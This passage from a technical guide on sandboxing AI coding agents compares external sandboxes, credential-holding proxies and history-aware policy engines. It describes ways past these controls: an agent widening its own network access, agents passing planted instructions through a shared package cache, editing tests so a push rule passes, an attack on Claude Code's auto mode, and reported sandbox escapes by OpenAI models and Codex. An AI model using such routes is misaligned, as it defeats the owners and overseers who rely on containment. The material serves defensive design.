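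Several sandboxes can also share a folder of skills. An agent that can write to the folder can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox will follow, so Docker treats these sandboxes as one trust boundary. Docker's documentation is inconsistent about whether new sandboxes can write to the folder by default, so owners should set this explicitly.

### The agent outside, its commands in a sandbox

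Willison (2026) built three sandbox prototypes with Prime Radiant, an AI research lab, and describes them in *External sandboxes for coding agents*. The coding agent (Claude Code, Codex or Pi) runs on the user's Mac as usual, but it sends its commands to a sandbox server on the same computer, which runs them in a separate Linux virtual machine. Commands there can affect the outside only through folders the user has mounted and, if the user turns it on, a proxy with a list of allowed hosts. All three sandboxes accept the same requests, so a user can change the sandbox without changing the agent.

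Willison considered running the whole agent inside the sandbox. He decided against it because an agent there can modify itself or its immediate surroundings, and because a boundary around the commands alone is well defined and easier to audit.

He also wants protection that doesn't depend on a model's judgement. He writes that Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review appear to work well, but they are tied to those products and still rely on a model to judge each action correctly. People who try cheaper or locally run models need the protection more, because those models make more mistakes and are easier to mislead. On his weblog, Willison (2026) also describes an attack on auto mode by the security researcher Johann Rehberger, who claims it works 80% of the time. In a few runs, auto mode let the malicious program start and then blocked Claude's attempt to stop it.

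With an external sandbox, the agent process keeps the user's access to the Mac, so this design works only if every tool that runs commands or changes files goes through the sandbox server. Willison's instructions for Pi therefore switch off its built-in tools. Cloudflare's guide to agent sandboxes likewise gives the model a single tool, which runs commands in the sandbox, so that the model doesn't use the agent's other file tools. Willison's sandboxes have a web page where the user can change the network rules. If the user forgets to disable a tool that runs on the Mac, the agent might be able to reach that page and widen its own access.

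Cloud services can use the same division. Agent Sandbox's *Self-Hosted Sandboxes* explains how a company can let Anthropic run the model and the conversation while the company's own servers carry out the tool calls. Each session gets a new pod (an isolated group of containers), which the system deletes afterwards. The recommended network rules let the pod only look up host names and contact Anthropic's API, so the company would have to allow access to the registry before an agent could install the missing package. One Anthropic key remains in the pod, where untrusted commands also run.

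| | Rules around each command | Whole agent in a virtual machine | Only commands in a sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example | Codex | Docker Sandboxes | Willison's prototypes |
| Where the harness runs | On the host, as the user | In the virtual machine | On the host, as the user |
| Can the agent's commands alter the harness? | Only if the policy lets them write to its files | Yes | Only if its files are in a writable mounted folder |
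| What stays unconfined | The harness, MCP servers and most reading | Local MCP servers | The harness and any tool that bypasses the sandbox |
| Where the package's install script runs | On the host, with reduced permissions | In the virtual machine | In the virtual machine |

Willison's objection to putting the agent inside the virtual machine matters most when the owner relies on the harness, for example to ask for approvals or keep an honest log, because code that can rewrite the harness can bypass the approvals and falsify the log. If the owner relies only on the virtual machine, tampering with the harness gains the agent much less, and keeping a complicated harness off the host is an advantage. Companies also choose differently for different products, and Willison notes that Anthropic uses operating-system rules for Claude Code on a user's computer but a full virtual machine for Claude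 Cowork.

### A request through a host-side proxy

All three placements can send network traffic through a proxy on the host side. The proxy can also hold passwords and access tokens, so the agent can use a service without having them. Cloudflare's *Dynamic, identity-aware, and secure Sandbox auth* (2026) describes such a proxy for sandboxes in the company's cloud.

Suppose the missing package is in a company's private registry, which requires a token. The package manager requests the package without a valid token. The sandbox's network rules direct the request to the proxy, which identifies the sandbox and checks whether that sandbox's policy allows the host. If it does, the proxy finds the token for this host and sandbox, adds it to a copy of the request and sends the copy to the registry. The registry accepts the request and returns the package, which the proxy passes back to the package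 manager. If the policy doesn't allow the host, the proxy neither retrieves the token nor forwards the request.

Some programs won't start without a token. Deno, which makes tools for running JavaScript, therefore puts a placeholder token inside its sandbox. Its proxy replaces the placeholder with the real token, but only in requests to the hosts listed for that token. If a malicious install script sends the placeholder elsewhere, the attacker gets a useless string.

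Cloudflare compares this approach with two common alternatives. The first is to put an ordinary token in the sandbox, which is simple but requires the owner to trust that nothing inside will leak it. The second is to give the sandbox proof of its identity, which it exchanges for a short-lived token. A stolen token is then useful only briefly, but many services don't support this exchange, and the agent still holds a working token for a while.

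Most web traffic is encrypted, so a proxy has to decrypt a request before it can add a token. Decrypting the request also lets the proxy check the destination more reliably than Claude Code's default proxy, which relies on the host name the program supplies. But the owner then has to protect both the stored tokens and a proxy that can read everything the agent sends through it.

Hiding the token doesn't stop the agent from using it. The proxy adds the token to any request that satisfies its rules, even one that results from a planted instruction, so it can become a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler. If the registry token also allows publishing, the agent could publish a malicious package without ever seeing the token. One of Cloudflare's examples rejects every request except GET, which programs normally use to fetch data. This kind of rule would let the agent download packages but would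 block ordinary uploads. A GET request can still carry data in its address, so the rule does more to prevent changes than leaks. The owner should also choose a read-only token.

Host-side rules can change while the sandbox is running. Cloudflare suggests opening the network while the sandbox fetches its dependencies and closing the network afterward. This limits the expected loss, which grows with every command that runs while the registry is open. In the running example, the agent discovers the missing package after the network has closed, so it has to ask for access. If the approver agrees, host-side code adds the registry for that sandbox, and the agent can run the same command again without changing anything inside the sandbox.

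### Strands Box and rules with a memory

A proxy that checks each request separately can't limit the combined effect of many permitted requests. A sample policy in Brooker's post allows any refund below 500 and checks only the refund being requested. An agent could make 100 refunds of 499, a total of 49,900, without violating the policy. A second rule has to limit the number of refunds or their total, and the enforcement point needs a record of earlier refunds to apply it.

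AWS released Strands Box, a sandbox that keeps such a history, in October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Strands Box*, it runs the agent inside a Seatbelt sandbox on a Mac and leaves it four ways to act. Shell commands and Python code each go through their own interpreter, calls to MCP servers go through a broker, and network traffic goes through a gateway. Each of these checkpoints sends actions to a policy engine, which refuses anything that no rule permits. The operating-system sandbox is meant to ensure that, in Brooker's words, "the policy layer is the only way out of the box".

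AWS explains that the engine uses Dogwood, a policy language whose rules can refer to an agent's past actions and their outcomes. InfoQ (2026) describes Dogwood as expressing what combined effect a sequence of tool calls is allowed to have. All four checkpoints write to the same event history, so a rule can connect a file that a Python script read with a web request that a shell command makes later.

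Suppose the owner of the project with the missing package allows requests to the registry but forbids any outbound request after the agent has read from a folder of customer data. In Strands Box, the agent can read files through the interpreters, which record each read, or the owner can grant it a folder directly in the configuration file. Only the operating system controls access to a folder granted this way, and the policy engine doesn't monitor what the agent does there.

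| Action, in order | Rules without history | With history, folder read through an interpreter | With history, folder granted directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Download the package | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Read a customer file | Allowed | Allowed and recorded | Allowed but not recorded |
| Contact the registry again | Allowed | Refused | Allowed |

In the last column, the rule is still in force but never applies, because the history lacks the event that should trigger it. An owner who grants the whole project folder directly for convenience could disable the rule this way without noticing. In the middle column, the rule works, but it blocks all later requests, including a harmless one for a second package.

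A history of the agent's actions also makes it possible to limit quantities. Brooker gives the example of capping a payments service at $100 a day. In the earlier cost model, a cap lowers L, the loss when misuse happens, so the owner can work out the largest possible daily loss in advance without estimating how likely misuse is. In another example from AWS, an agent may post to the messaging service Slack three times in ten minutes. A fourth post in that time fails with an error that names the rule, so the agent can tell that it should wait.

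Some rules depend on events that the agent can influence. Brooker suggests allowing an agent to push code to a shared repository only after the tests pass. An agent that can edit the tests can make them pass without fixing anything. The history would correctly record a successful test run even if the code was still broken. The owner therefore has to prevent the agent from editing the tests or run a separate copy of them.

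The policies are also hard to write. Brooker acknowledges that Dogwood rules can look difficult to read, but says that the leading coding agents already write them well. AWS provides a skill to help them. An agent can reasonably draft these rules, but someone else has to approve them, and a person who finds the language hard to read could easily miss a rule that permits too much.

Strands Box also relies on more code being correct than a simpler sandbox does. Its trusted computing base includes interpreters and software that intercepts network protocols, both of which are complicated. Brooker concedes this and warns that "bugs could mean bypassed policy". AWS wrote this code in Rust, which prevents many memory errors, and says it has invested in testing, but the product is still a developer preview.

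A policy engine's extra code is worthwhile for rules that depend on the agent's earlier actions, because a basic operating-system sandbox can't express them. Relying on the engine makes less sense for a limit that a simpler mechanism can enforce. If an agent should never read a certain folder, leaving that folder out of the sandbox protects it even when the policy engine has a bug.

### Allowed services that extend the agent's reach

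A network policy lists the hosts an agent may contact, but those hosts may pass data on to others. GitLab warns that an agent that takes over an allowed service also gains that service's connections. For example, if a registry can reach the company's internal network, allowing the agent to contact the registry may give it an indirect route there. The list can also be incomplete. GitLab's sandbox always allows four destinations, including the GitLab server itself, regardless of what the project lists.

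Agents in sandboxes that can't contact each other may still communicate through a service they share. Willison quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green's account of agents in separate sandboxes leaving instructions for one another in a shared package cache, a server that keeps copies of downloaded packages. The instructions changed what the receiving agents did. A company might set up such a cache to avoid giving its agents access to the public registry. Giving the agents read-only access to the cache, or giving each project its own cache, would be safer.

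Broad entries make these connections harder to foresee. Docker's default rules allow all addresses under googleapis.com, which covers many services besides the AI ones that agents need. Willison says that Anthropic's account of how it contains Claude also describes a case the company had missed, where data could leave through its own API.

### Bugs in the enforcing code

The guarantee that F(x) ⊆ E depends on the enforcing code being correct. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of their sandbox and into a company that hosts AI models (Fadilpašić, 2026, *OpenAI says its models escaped a sandbox and breached Hugging Face*). So even a design that is sound on paper can need a second barrier. A proxy that keeps credentials on another machine helps, because an agent that escapes its sandbox won't find them on the computer it reaches.

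Where the enforcing code runs matters as well as its quality. IlSoftware.it's *Codex evade dalla sandbox e riesce a eseguire comandi sul PC host* described two Codex flaws that OpenAI has since corrected. In both, part of the enforcement sat inside the environment it was supposed to control. Such code has to withstand attacks from the programs it confines. Codex's Windows setup avoids one such weakness by storing the sandbox accounts' passwords where those accounts can't read them. Otherwise, a command in the offline account might be able to switch to the online one.

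Operating-system enforcement is still worth having, since in Jing's simulation it stopped most of the attacks that got past every other check. But an extra layer helps most if it can't fail in the same way as the others. A flaw in the agent's kernel may also defeat a second set of rules in that kernel, but a firewall on a separate machine still works.

### Harm within the limits

An agent can also cause harm without crossing any boundary. If the owner lets it edit the project, it can delete a good file or add a security flaw to the code, and the sandbox will correctly allow both. If the approver grants access to the registry, the agent can install a malicious package from it. The virtual machine protects the developer's computer, but the finished program may carry the package to customers.

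A gateway that approves a call to a tool doesn't control what the tool then does, so the tool can have effects beyond those in the policy. Brooker notes that his design requires tools that an agent can't trick into unexpected side effects. He thinks cloud services mostly meet this requirement because their builders already assume hostile customers. A company's internal tool may have no such protection if its developers expected only colleagues to use it.

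Some of this harm is reversible. A developer can discard a bad change to the code if the agent worked in a private copy, and can delete a virtual machine that contains a malicious package. Nobody can recall a secret that has left through an allowed host or a payment the recipient has already spent. For those actions, the owner needs to set a low cap or approve each one, even when they are within the sandbox's limits.
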